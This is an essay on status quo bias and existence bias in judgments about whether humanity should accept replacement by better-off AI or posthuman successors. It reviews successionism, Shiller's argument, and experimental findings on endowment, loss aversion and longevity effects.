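# Status quo bias, existence bias and the reversal test in judgments about preserving humanity

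## Why a preference for humanity is accused of bias

Status quo bias is a tendency to prefer an option because it is the current state of affairs. Existence bias is a related tendency to treat the mere existence of something as evidence that it is good. Some philosophers suspect that biases like these lead people to judge that humanity should continue and that no other beings should take its place, however good their lives. Others reply that a preference for what already exists can be rational. The dispute is mostly within ethics, but it draws on experimental psychology, and in the past decade or so people who build AI have also taken it up.

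A thought experiment makes this judgment explicit. Suppose that humanity could end without any killing. People freely choose to have fewer children, and over several generations the last human beings live out long and comfortable lives. Meanwhile, other beings take over the world, either machines or descendants of ours with heavily altered biology. Everyone knows for certain that they are conscious. Their lives and their society are better than ours by the standards of whoever is considering the offer. Someone who values happiness can assume that these beings are happier, and someone who finds a life without struggle shallow can assume that they struggle as much as is good for them. Should humanity accept being replaced in this way?

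This is the replacement offer, and the beings who would follow humanity are its successors. Many people refuse the offer. Some doubt that anyone could know whether a machine feels anything, or expect that any real replacement would be violent. Those are sensible worries about actual proposals, but the offer rules them out by stipulation. A refusal is puzzling when it comes from someone who accepts every stipulation. Such a person may say that replacement would be the end of *us*, or that what people have built should stay in human hands, and may have trouble saying anything more.

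The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in a 2017 paper, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, that humanity should make way for artificial creatures. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, and that the builders can leave out human failings such as cruelty and the decay of ageing. He also holds that we should make a fairly small sacrifice if it would make later generations much better off, even if our choice changes who will belong to those generations. Many people already accept a similar principle about harm when they say it is wrong to enrich ourselves by wrecking the climate, although the people who suffer for it will owe their existence to our decision. Shiller sees no stable way to accept that principle and reject his own. Since artificial creatures could live much better than human beings on the same land,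 energy and materials, he concludes that they should take our place through generational replacement or a gradual petering out of humanity, and never by force. He calls this the "good and decent thing" to do and leaves open whether it is a duty.

### The public dispute over successionism

Successionism, the view that replacing humanity with suitable AI successors would be acceptable or good, has open defenders. In September 2025, Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on building a "worthy successor" to humanity. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Faggella warned his audience against questions that "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes", and asked whether humanity is the best carrier for the flame of consciousness. The audience applauded loudly. Brad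 Carson, a former member of Congress, attended to voice his disagreement, saying, "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that it would be fine if no humans survived. He reasoned that the human spirit would in some sense live on because companies train AI on human text.

On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reproduces the post and the reaction of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who took it to mean that the world's richest man "is ready to replace humans with machines". The metaphor suggests replacement, because a bootloader has nothing left to do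 once the main system runs, but Marcus's reading goes further than the post. Musk did not write that human beings should disappear, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes him as still concerned about AI safety.

Opponents have become just as blunt. *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, distinguishes two routes to successionism. Utilitarians want the greatest total well-being and may conclude that AIs could produce more of it than people can with the same resources. Accelerationists want more intelligence and complexity in the universe and regard AI as the rightful heir. The essay quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton as saying of human extinction that if humanity really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK." It also cites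 estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, that roughly one in ten people who work in AI would accept the end of humanity because they think AI will be morally better than we are, and roughly one in twenty because they think it will be fitter for survival. One person's estimates are weak evidence, but even a much lower figure would mean that some people in a position to influence AI hold this view. As a remedy, the essay proposes an ethics in which people care for others in proportion to how closely connected they are.

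In 2015 Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", an unjustified favouring of one's own species, because Musk objected to letting digital minds take over. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* relays remarks from the Wall Street Journal in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier describes a small but well-placed group in AI who think that ordinary people can't be trusted on the subject, because a "reprehensible mind virus" makes them favour people over AI. Lanier does not share this view.

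Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. This is related to the view that humanity should be replaced, but it is a different view, because someone can hold it and still want human beings to flourish under such an AI for ever.

### What would end, and what would not

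People who agree that human extinction would be terrible may mean different things by it. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, notes that most people take the phrase to mean that *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever. Many futurists, however, count any successors as part of humanity, though some require that the successors have a moral status comparable to ours. On this broader definition, our species could disappear fairly soon without human extinction having occurred. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds no clear agreement among philosophers on what "humanity" means. According to AI Frontiers, the now-closed Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", meaning threats to any Earth-originating intelligent life, including AI, from "hx-risk", meaning threats to human beings.

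The species can end with or without successors. If an engineered pandemic killed everyone tomorrow, nobody would remain to carry on science or friendship. Under the replacement offer the species also ends, but a civilisation continues. Successors also differ in where they come from. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) contrasts machines that people build from scratch, which would displace us like an invasive species on an island, with humans who transform themselves, perhaps by uploading their minds or merging with AI. Many in Silicon Valley want the transformed humans but reject the machines built from scratch. The investor Peter Thiel may be an example. When the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him in June 2025 whether the human race should survive, he hesitated at length and then said yes. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025)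 recounts that he immediately added that people should be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

Torres also distinguishes the process of going extinct, which can involve suffering and early death, from the state of being extinct, in which there are no later generations. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the loss of those generations was by far the greater evil. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He held that the gap between the two wars is much larger than the gap between peace and the lesser war, because only the total war prevents all future value. The replacement offer removes both grounds for alarm, since nobody suffers in the process and the world afterwards is full of beings with excellent lives.

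Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, divides philosophical views about extinction into three families: equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist. Equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the process of dying out, so a painless, voluntary end would not be bad. Further-loss views hold that the absence of humanity is an additional loss, however humanity died out. Pro-extinctionist views hold that being extinct would be better than continuing, for instance because life contains so much suffering or because humans are destroying the biosphere. Torres also counts successionists as pro-extinctionists, since they favor replacing *Homo sapiens*.

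Set the replacement offer beside these families and the refuser's position narrows. An equivalence view supplies no complaint against it. Nor does every further-loss view: a utilitarian who mourns the lost well-being of future generations will find that the successors more than make it up. Anyone who objects to the extinction itself must therefore believe in a further loss that no successor could make good, however well it lived. (Opposition to successionism in practice doesn't require this belief. Torres, one of its fiercest critics, holds an equivalence view with some qualifications, and can object to the killing or coercion that an actual replacement would probably involve.)

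### The bias argument

It is this belief in an irreplaceable loss that critics put down to bias. Their argument has three premises:

1. People tend to favour what already exists.
2. This tendency produces the refusal of the replacement offer.
3. Once one sets the tendency aside, no good reason for the refusal remains.

Therefore the refusal should carry little or no weight in deciding whether replacement would be good.

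Shiller comes closest to this in print. He grants that attachment to our own species is understandable, but denies that "any weighty justification can be found" for it and connects it with "well-known biases in favor of our sex, subculture, race, or species". These are biases towards one's own group, whereas premise 1 concerns a bias towards whatever is already in place. A person can have either without the other. A traveller with no stake in a foreign country may still feel that its old customs should stay as they are, and a revolutionary may be loyal to his own people while wanting to change everything about how they live. Both biases favour preserving humanity, because the species that exists is also ours.

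That coincidence makes premise 2 hard to establish. Premise 1 is a general claim in psychology, and experimenters can test it by keeping the options fixed and changing only which one people believe is already in place. If preferences shift with the label, and the drawbacks of switching don't explain the shift, the tendency is real. But a general tendency doesn't establish the cause of a particular judgment. Supporting premise 2 requires evidence about judgments on humanity in particular, and that evidence must distinguish a preference for what exists from loyalty, disbelief in the stipulations, and reluctance to be the one who brings about humanity's end.

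Premise 3 denies that any good reason exists, so no experiment can establish it, but its defenders can support it by examining the proposed reasons one at a time. Shiller does this with three objections before he mentions bias. The first is that imperfection gives human life its depth, and he replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections are best for them. The second is that medicine might perfect human beings instead, and he replies that building new lives will probably be easier than repairing old ones, and that human bodies will still need a lot of food and space. The third is that human beings add to the world's diversity, and he replies that artificial creatures could vary far more. He admits that there may be some value he has not sufficiently considered, and that a sceptic may take his whole argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. Defenders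 of premise 3 can also use the reversal test, which puts the burden of justification on anyone who rejects a change in one direction. That person must say whether the opposite change would be good and, if not, why the current value is best.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, one that undermines a belief by appealing to its causes. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees reads 20 in any weather, so someone who learns that it is stuck should stop relying on it, even though the room may be at 20 degrees. Similarly, if people would have endorsed whatever species they found in existence, their endorsement of humanity is no evidence of its merits. A debunking argument leaves open whether the belief is true, and on most questions it would leave the judge undecided. Here it may instead support accepting the offer, which stipulates that the successors' lives are better. If the refusal is discounted,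 nothing is left to weigh against that advantage.

The tendency to favour existing things is like a stuck thermometer only if it doesn't respond to what matters. Suppose, as the philosopher G. A. Cohen believed, that the fact that a valuable thing already exists is itself a reason to keep it. Then people who favour existing things are responding to something real, perhaps too strongly, and showing that they have the tendency does not by itself discredit their judgment. Premises 1 and 2 explain the refusal, but they justify dismissing it only when combined with premise 3 or something close to it. The dismissal must also be proportionate. If the tendency accounts for half the strength of someone's refusal, the other half still needs an answer.

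A defender of the refusal can begin by claiming only that there is a pro tanto reason to keep humanity, meaning a reason that counts for something but can be outweighed. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is a pro tanto reason to go. If a neighbour collapses on the way, helping her matters more, but one still owes the friend an apology because the promise counted. A single pro tanto reason for keeping humanity would make premise 3 false as it stands, provided it doesn't merely restate the bias. It might still fail to justify refusing, because the successors' lives could be so much better that they outweigh it. It might also require very little. Shiller suggests that if a species is worth preserving for its own sake, a token number of human beings in small communities would probably be enough, with nearly everything else going to their successors.

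## Status quo bias

The first premise of the bias argument, that people tend to favour what already exists, rests largely on experiments that vary only which option is described as already in place. One group chooses from a list that doesn't identify any option as the current arrangement. Other groups choose from the same list, but each group's description presents a different option as the current arrangement. The experimenters then compare how often each group chooses each option.

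Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires of this kind to 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. In one question the student has inherited a large sum from a great-uncle and must choose where to invest it. In the other versions a significant part of the inheritance is already in one of the investments, and the student decides whether to leave it there. The question states that taxes and brokers' fees for switching are insignificant. When all four investments were on offer, the students chose as follows:

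| Investment | Share choosing it when it was the current investment | Share when no investment was current | Share when another investment was current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Each investment was chosen most often when the money was already in it. But the groups were small, and municipal bonds are the only investment for which the gap between the first and last columns is hard to attribute to chance. The evidence for a general tendency comes from pooling this question with five others, on matters such as job offers, car colours and a road safety budget. Across the versions with two, three and four options, 46 of 66 options followed the expected order, being most popular as the status quo, less popular when no option was the status quo,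 and least popular when another option was. By chance alone, roughly one option in six would follow that order.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the pooled results in two equations, where N is the share an option gets on the bare list:

- share as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83N
- share when another option is the status quo = 0.83N

By these equations, if two election candidates would split the vote evenly as newcomers, either would win by 59% to 41% as the incumbent. They offer this as an illustration of scale, not a theory of elections. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that an option gains 17 percentage points when it, rather than a rival, is the status quo, whatever its initial popularity. When the students later heard about the pattern, most accepted that it existed but were slightly sceptical that they would show it themselves.

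### Electricity, mugs and towels

Hypothetical questions might exaggerate status quo bias or miss it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including the one they already had. Of those with the more reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with the less reliable supply, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and 5.8% chose the first group's service.

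The two groups had nearly opposite preferences, each favoring the service it already had. But the households had not been randomly assigned to their service. A family used to steady power may have bought equipment that depends on it, while a family used to power cuts may have found inexpensive ways to cope. Some of the difference could reflect what suited each household by the time of the survey.

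Random assignment removes this difficulty. Bostrom and Ord also describe an experiment in which students filled in a short questionnaire, and the experimenters then gave one group decorated mugs and the other large Swiss chocolate bars. Any student could swap by raising a card marked "Trade", but about 90% kept what they had. If ownership made no difference, about half should have swapped, whichever gift was more popular. For example, if 70% of people prefer chocolate, then 70% of the mug owners and 30% of the chocolate owners should want to trade, which averages 50% when the groups are the same size.

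In *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, Fehr and Kübler (2022) ran a similar experiment on a representative sample of German households. Interviewers gave each household either a towel or a notebook with a pen, worth about five euros, and offered a swap at the end of the interview. Of about 2,800 respondents, 32% traded, which is well short of half but far more than in the student experiment. Economists use the term "endowment effect" for the underlying tendency to value a thing more once one owns it.

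### How well the 1988 results hold up

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the 1988 questions online with American participants, 311 in a first round and 316 a year later. They preregistered both rounds, publishing their plans before collecting the data. They judged the original samples too small to give precise estimates. They reported the strength of each effect as Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions. A rise in an option's share from 25% to 49% gives an h of about 0.5, which counts as medium.

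The road safety question, about dividing a budget between safer cars and safer highways, produced the clearest effect. Every division of the money was more popular as the current one than as an alternative, with an h of at least 0.44 in both rounds. For job offers from colleges, h ranged from 0.27 to 0.75, and for the inherited investments from 0.16 to 0.47, though several of the differences in those two questions were not statistically significant. The fourth question was about the colour of a car that the participant had ordered but could still change. The 1988 result largely failed to replicate for this question, as no colour was reliably more popular in both rounds when it was the one on order.

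The failure is informative because the buyer only has to tell the dealer to change the colour, and knows exactly what the new colour will be. Xiao and colleagues suggest that participants could still read hidden drawbacks or uncertainties into the other questions. A new job, for instance, means moving house and finding new friends. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had conceded that a respondent might keep the existing split of the road safety budget by assuming that someone had picked it for good reason. The effect was therefore clearest in a question where keeping the status quo had a sensible rationale, and weakest where it had almost none. Four questions are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that these experiments partly measure reasonable inference rather than error.

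### Why people stay put

Whether a preference for the status quo is a mistake depends on its cause. The preference can be reasonable when switching is expensive. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, gives the example of the United States, which might be better off with the metric system but would have to spend heavily to adopt it. Uncertainty or the effort of deciding can also justify staying with an option that is good enough. A cyclist who always takes the same route may miss a nicer one, but she doesn't have to choose a route every morning. These reasons do little to justify refusing the replacement offer while accepting all its stipulations, because those stipulations make it certain that the successors would have better lives.

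The best-known psychological explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Economists express it with a coefficient, λ. In the simplest version, a gain of x dollars has a value of x and a loss of x dollars has a value of −λx. If λ = 2, losing ten dollars is as bad as gaining twenty is good. For example, a tenant might find two flats equally attractive if she lived in neither, one for its garden and the other for its short commute. Once she lives in the flat with the garden, moving means losing the garden and gaining the short commute. If the loss counts double, she stays. If she had started in the other flat, she would have stayed there for the same reason.

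*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average loss aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between 1.820 and 2.102. However, much of the earlier research used students. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) surveyed representative samples totaling 3,000 Americans and found that about half were loss *tolerant*, meaning they accepted gambles that would lose them money on average. In one sample, 60% accepted an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, compared with 28% of a group of undergraduates. Loss aversion may also depend on the size of the stakes. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Zeif and Yechiam (2022) found no loss aversion for small amounts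 in five studies that presented gains and losses symmetrically.

It is also uncertain whether loss aversion explains the status quo effect even in people who show it. Fehr and Kübler measured loss aversion in their German respondents with hypothetical gambles and found no relation to who traded the towel or the notebook. Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, proposes the simpler explanation that people leave things alone unless they have a motive to change them. He asked 110 undergraduates to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and offered them an effortless swap for one from the other city. More than 85% kept their coin, which loss aversion cannot explain because they had nothing to lose by swapping.

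Keeping the coin is not a mistake, because the other coin is no better. Gal's account applies more widely because people's preferences are often vague. Someone may feel no clear difference between a mug and five dollars, or between a mug and six, and so keep what they already have in both cases. If a motive to improve things is enough to overcome inertia, then a person who really believed that the successors' world would be better should have little trouble preferring it. But few comparisons are vaguer than one between two civilisations, and a person can agree that one is better without feeling the difference.

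Regret is another possible cause. People tend to regret a bad outcome more when it follows from a new action than when it follows from leaving things as they were. Samuelson and Zeckhauser give the example of parents who would never leave a sleeping baby alone in its crib during a fifteen-minute errand by car, but readily take the baby along, although the drive is arguably about ten times as dangerous. The parents would indeed feel terrible if the house caught fire, and avoiding regret makes sense when one's own peace of mind is at stake, but here it leads them to choose the greater danger for the child. A similar distinction applies to loss aversion. The tenant has a reason to stay if losing the garden would really hurt her more than the shorter commute would please her, but if she merely gives the loss double weight when judging which flat is better, she has misjudged the flats. Since keeping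 the status quo usually means doing nothing, some of the measured effect may be a preference for inaction, which other experiments have tried to isolate.

### Two definitions

Because the causes vary, philosophers use the term in two ways. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as "an inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo". They are therefore unsure whether the mug experiment they discuss demonstrates it. The students may have quickly grown attached to their mugs, and it is not irrational to keep an object one has come to like. If so, the students had no status quo bias in this sense, even though 90% of them kept their gifts.

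Nebel uses the neutral sense, in which preferring something because it is the status quo may or may not be irrational. "Because" refers to the person's motive, which may be one of several and need not be conscious. One sign of such a preference, he says, is that it would disappear if the person learned that the outcome was not the status quo. For example, a woman shows this sign if she likes her present flat only because she lives there and would have passed it over in a list of strangers' flats, but not if she would have picked it from that list.

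An example from Samuelson and Zeckhauser shows how a choice could meet one definition of status quo bias without meeting the other. The West German government once had to relocate a small town to make way for a strip mine. Its planners offered the residents scores of layouts for the new site, and the residents chose one very much like the winding streets of the old town, which had grown up over centuries without a plan. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suspect that the residents might have kept any layout with so long a history. If so, the choice was status quo bias as Nebel defines it. It was also status quo bias as Bostrom and Ord define it only if the residents were wrong to care about the shape of their old town, and counting how many people chose each plan could not establish whether they were.

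The standard experiments have the same limit. They compare groups that differ only in which option is current, so they are well suited to detecting Nebel's sign. To find irrationality, researchers must also rule out every good reason for keeping the current option. They can exclude switching costs and missing information one at a time. Bostrom and Ord point out that later experiments have excluded many such factors, but admit that "it is hard to prove irrationality or bias". No experiment, however, can exclude a reason of the kind Cohen proposed, which Nebel also defends. The bias argument is mistaken if it relies on experiments on the neutral kind of bias to classify refusing the replacement offer as the irrational kind.

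### From portfolios to the good of the world

Choices about investments and mugs also differ greatly from judgments about what would be good for the world. One difference makes a preference for the status quo harder to defend in ethical judgments. A student may keep a mug simply because she likes it, but Bostrom and Ord argue that when a person judges whether an outcome is ethically better, his own liking for the current state does not make it better. He must still count everyone's distress at a change among its consequences. On their view, someone would not be justified in calling a world with humanity in it better merely because he was used to it.

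The experiment closest to such judgments concerns public policy. In *Loss Aversion and Status-Quo Label Bias*, Bar-Hillel (2004) had respondents rate the attractiveness of various policies and list their pros and cons. Respondents rated a policy as more attractive when they thought it was already in force. This is better evidence for the bias argument than the portfolio choices are, because respondents only rated the policies and didn't have to switch anything, so inertia and the trouble of switching can't easily explain the result. However, respondents may have assumed that an existing policy had worked in practice.

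Purely for a sense of scale, if the equations from 1988 held for the replacement offer and 90 people in 100 refused it, about 73 would still prefer humanity with the roles reversed, so that the successors already inhabited the world and humanity was the proposed replacement. A bias of that size could change the result of a close vote, but it would leave most of the refusals unexplained. The real bias might be much larger. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected stronger effects outside the laboratory, where people have lived with the status quo and invested in it. The experiments in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* also suggest that dissimilarity between the options, which is extreme in some versions of the offer, may be an important factor.

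Researchers cannot measure status quo bias in judgments about preserving humanity as they would in judgments about a road safety budget. For the budget, they can tell one group that cars currently get 70% of the money and another group that cars get 30%, and both groups will believe it. They cannot put anyone in a world where humanity is not the status quo, so at best they can ask people to imagine one in which humanity's successors are already here and living well, and someone proposes to replace them with human beings. Someone who sides with humanity in the actual world but with the successors in the imagined one would show Nebel's sign of status quo bias. If someone preferred human beings in both worlds, loyalty to the species would be a more likely explanation than status quo bias.

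## Existence bias

Existence bias is an inference from "this exists" to "this is good", whereas status quo bias is a preference between options. A person can make this inference without choosing, owning or losing anything. For example, someone might find six-sided snowflakes prettier after learning that most snowflakes have six sides. The students who kept their Denver quarters showed a preference for what they had, but gave no sign of believing that a Denver quarter was the better coin. Existence bias can contribute to status quo bias, since people who think the current arrangement is good have a motive to keep it, but either can occur alone.

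Existence bias is a more plausible source of error in judgments about humanity than status quo bias. Someone who only imagines the replacement offer doesn't switch anything and would die long before the last human generation, so inertia and loss aversion should affect her judgment less. She could still slip from thinking that human beings exist to thinking that they ought to exist.

The psychologists Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall looked for this inference in a series of experiments in 2009. The economist Robin Hanson quotes their summary in a blog post, *Status Quo Institution Bias*. In the first two studies, participants rated an existing state of affairs more favourably than an alternative. One scenario concerned a possible change to a university's degree requirements. The change would take effect in ten years, too late to affect any current student, so participants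 had no self-interested reason to favour the current rule.

In the third study, participants imagined a future event, which made them think it was more likely, and the more likely they thought it was, the more favorably they judged it. In the fourth, the researchers varied how common they said a form was, and participants found it more attractive the more common they believed it to be. Eidelman and colleagues concluded that people see the status quo as "good, right, attractive, tasty, and desirable".

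The third result complicates the bias argument. If people think better of what they expect to happen, those who expect humanity to last will be biased towards humanity, while those who regard replacement as inevitable will be biased towards the successors. For example, an engineer may approve of machines replacing humanity partly because he is sure it will happen.

### Older is better

If people think better of something because it exists, they may think even better of it if it has existed for a long time. The same three psychologists tested this in five further studies, published in 2010 and described in the University of Arkansas' *Longer is Better?* The first study again used degree requirements. Participants rated a requirement more positively the longer they believed it had been in force. However, the scenario involved a possible change, so loss aversion could explain the result.

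The second study therefore did not ask participants to choose. According to Pacific Standard's *Lure of Tradition*, 91 students at the University of Maine read a short essay that described acupuncture as 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 years old. The older they believed the practice to be, the more they agreed with statements such as "I think acupuncture is a good technique." That may be sensible, because patients have had more time to notice if an older treatment doesn't work.

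The next two studies used things whose quality shouldn't depend on age. In one, 29 students at the University of Arkansas saw a reproduction of *Moon Landscape*, an abstract painting by Max Beckmann, with a questionnaire that dated it to 1905 or 2005. Students who saw the earlier date found the painting more pleasing. In the other, participants gave a live oak a higher aesthetic rating the older they thought it was. But participants in both studies could have reasoned that an old painting or tree must be one that other people admired.

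In the fifth study, all participants ate the same chocolate. Half believed the brand had been on sale for 73 years and half believed it had been on sale for three, and the first group rated the chocolate higher. When asked for reasons, participants mentioned taste, texture and smell, and nobody volunteered the brand's age or other people's opinions.

The chocolate result is the strongest evidence of the five, because participants had direct experience of the chocolate and seemed unaware that its age was influencing them. The painting result is weaker, partly because the sample was very small, at 29 people. An abstract painting from 1905 would also have been remarkably early, so people could reasonably admire it more for its date, although that hardly explains why they would find it more pleasant to look at.

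### Replications and reversals

Eidelman later helped rerun the degree scenario, and this time participants rated the existing rule no more favourably. Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024), in *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, asked 137 undergraduates to compare a requirement of 32 credit hours in a student's main subject with a requirement of 38. One group believed 32 was the current rule, another believed 38 was, and a third read about a new programme that had no rule yet. All three groups averaged between 5.1 and 5.5 on a nine-point scale running from 32 hours to 38, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

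Blanchar and his co-authors did find the effect in two other studies. One asked 111 students about two candidates for a city council, and the other asked 130 students whether a city should allow billboards. In both, opinion shifted towards the candidate or law the students believed was already in place, by somewhat less than one point on a nine-point scale. That is roughly half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. An incumbent has won an election, however, which is some evidence of merit.

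In all three studies, participants also demanded more and stronger reasons for a change than for keeping things as they were, even in the degree study, where they didn't think the existing rule was any better. In the billboard study, which included a table of evidence, students judged that evidence favouring the current law justified keeping it much more than changing it, but that evidence of the same strength for the alternative justified keeping and changing about equally. Someone might likewise refuse the replacement offer because she holds the successors to a standard that she never applies to humanity, even if she doesn't believe that humanity is better. Extra scrutiny is prudent when a description may be wrong, but the offer's description of the successors is correct by stipulation.

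Smiley and Fisher reported in 2022 that people think better of a technology if they believe it is older than they are, but this related finding has also been hard to reproduce. Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, repeated the experiment with 396 people, who read that aerogel, an obscure ultralight material, was invented 15 years before or after their birth. On a scale from −3 to 3, people who read that it was older than they were rated its impact on society at 1.15, and the others rated it at 1.04. The difference was 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 in the original, and was not statistically significant. But Wu's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.30, so the original figure could still be right.

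Averages may also hide opposite tendencies among individuals. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reports two studies in which people who resist change showed signs of both biases, whereas people who accept change rated long-standing or common things less favourably. In a reanalysis of earlier data, the Americans who favoured a long-standing practice were those who identified as more Republican. Blanchar and Eidelman (2021), in *Implications Of Longevity Bias For Explaining, Evaluating, And Responding To Social Inequality*, likewise found that people differ in how readily they equate age with goodness, and that this difference predicts how legitimate they think social inequality is.

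Premise 1 of the bias argument, that people tend to favour what already exists, is therefore too simple. If these findings carry over to humanity, existence bias makes people who dislike change more likely to refuse the replacement offer, and the opposite bias makes people who like change more likely to accept it. A critic who attributes refusal to bias would also have to show that acceptance comes from something better than bias.

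### Why people draw the inference

Tworek and Cimpian (2016), in *Bias in Explanation Underlies "Is"-to-"Ought" Inferences*, trace the inference from "is" to "ought" to the way people explain things. When people wonder why something is so, they usually think first of facts about the thing itself rather than its history. Asked why lovers give roses on Valentine's Day, most people would think of how roses look. The real reason has more to do with businesses that needed a flower they could import in bulk from countries with milder Februaries. Explaining the custom by the nature of roses makes it seem inevitable, which can easily make it seem right.

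In their first study, 122 adults read factual passages about common American habits, such as eating pizza and driving to work, and rated whether things should be that way. People who preferred explanations of the rose-petal kind also approved more of the habits. The correlation was 0.30, and education, intelligence, politics and belief in a just world did not account for it. To test whether such explanations cause the approval, Tworek and Cimpian then manipulated them in one study with adults and another with children. They conclude from all five studies, with 629 participants, that the explanations contribute to the approval.

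People tend to explain human dominance of the Earth in the same way, crediting human intelligence more readily than the asteroid that killed off most of the dinosaurs and left room for mammals. If Tworek and Cimpian are right, thinking about such accidents should weaken the sense that humans are what ought to be here. An experiment could test whether it also makes people more willing to accept successors to humanity.

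### When survival is evidence of quality

Inferring goodness from existence is sometimes reasonable. A thing's survival is evidence that it is good if good things of its kind are more likely to survive than bad ones. Suppose that half of all new restaurants are good, and that 60% of the good ones but only 20% of the bad ones last ten years. Out of 100 new restaurants, 30 good ones and 10 bad ones survive, so a restaurant that has lasted ten years has a 75% chance of being good. If good and bad restaurants closed at the same rate, the chance would stay at 50% however old the restaurant was.

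According to Pacific Standard, Eidelman and colleagues accept that time often weeds out inferior products. In *Status Quo Institution Bias*, Hanson makes a similar concession about things people have adapted to their needs. He would rather keep the parts in his car than replace them with random objects, and he thinks that where institutions varied from place to place, the better ones probably spread further. But he finds people far too eager to believe their institutions are well designed. Slavery and child labour, Tworek and Cimpian's examples, were common throughout history, partly because the people harmed had little power to end them.

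In the case of a species, natural selection does the weeding, and what it weeds out is failure to reproduce. That *Homo sapiens* has lasted some 300,000 years shows that human beings have been good at leaving descendants. Some of the traits that helped them, such as parental love, also make lives better. Others, such as a readiness to attack the neighbouring group, may have helped just as much. Cockroaches have been around far longer, and few people count that in their favour. (One reply to the reversal test, that evolution has already tuned human traits to a local optimum, has to bridge the same gap between reproductive success and goodness.)

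Human practices have been selected for their merits more than human genes have. People have compared and repaired their medicines, laws and farming methods, and discarded many that failed, so the survival of the rest is some evidence that they are good. But that is a reason to keep the practices, which humanity's successors could also do.

Survival is even less useful as evidence under the replacement offer. The offer stipulates how well the successors live compared with us, so humanity's age adds no information on that point, much as a regular customer learns little about a restaurant's food from the date over the door. In an actual proposal, humanity's age would matter again, because nobody could be certain how the successors would fare, and human societies at least have a record. Anyone who accepts the stipulations and still refuses must treat existence as something other than evidence.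 Cohen's view does this, because it applies only to things that we already know to be valuable.

### Metzinger's existence bias

Thomas Metzinger's *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017) uses the phrase "existence bias" in a different sense. Metzinger, a philosopher, imagines a benevolent superintelligent AI that respects human values and reasons about ethics better than any human. It discovers that evolved creatures suffer much more than they realise, and that their lives almost never reach even a neutral balance. It also notices that people think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier, and infers that by our own values, reducing suffering comes first. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

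The AI in this scenario is an anti-natalist, meaning it thinks coming into existence is bad. Anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children so that humanity ends peacefully, without anyone being killed. Metzinger writes that human beings can't accept the AI's conclusion because of their existence bias: "we will simply do almost anything to prolong our own existence". He offers the scenario as a tool for thinking, not a prediction, and grants that its claim about suffering might be false.

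In the German version, Metzinger (2017) writes about a survival drive (*Überlebenstrieb*) and what Buddhist philosophers called the thirst for existence. This is a craving, whereas Eidelman's participants made an inference about quality. Someone who thinks the world is dreadful but is terrified of dying has the craving without making the inference.

The craving for existence explains little about the replacement offer as it stands, because the offer lets everyone live out a long life. People may also crave the continuation of their species, but Metzinger's charge concerns preferring existence to nonexistence, and successors exist as much as we do. A critic who discounts the judgment that human life should go on because it comes from this craving must be equally suspicious of his own pleasure at the thought of a world full of thriving machines. Metzinger himself has long argued for a moratorium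 on creating artificial consciousness, since people might copy conscious systems in huge numbers and multiply suffering.

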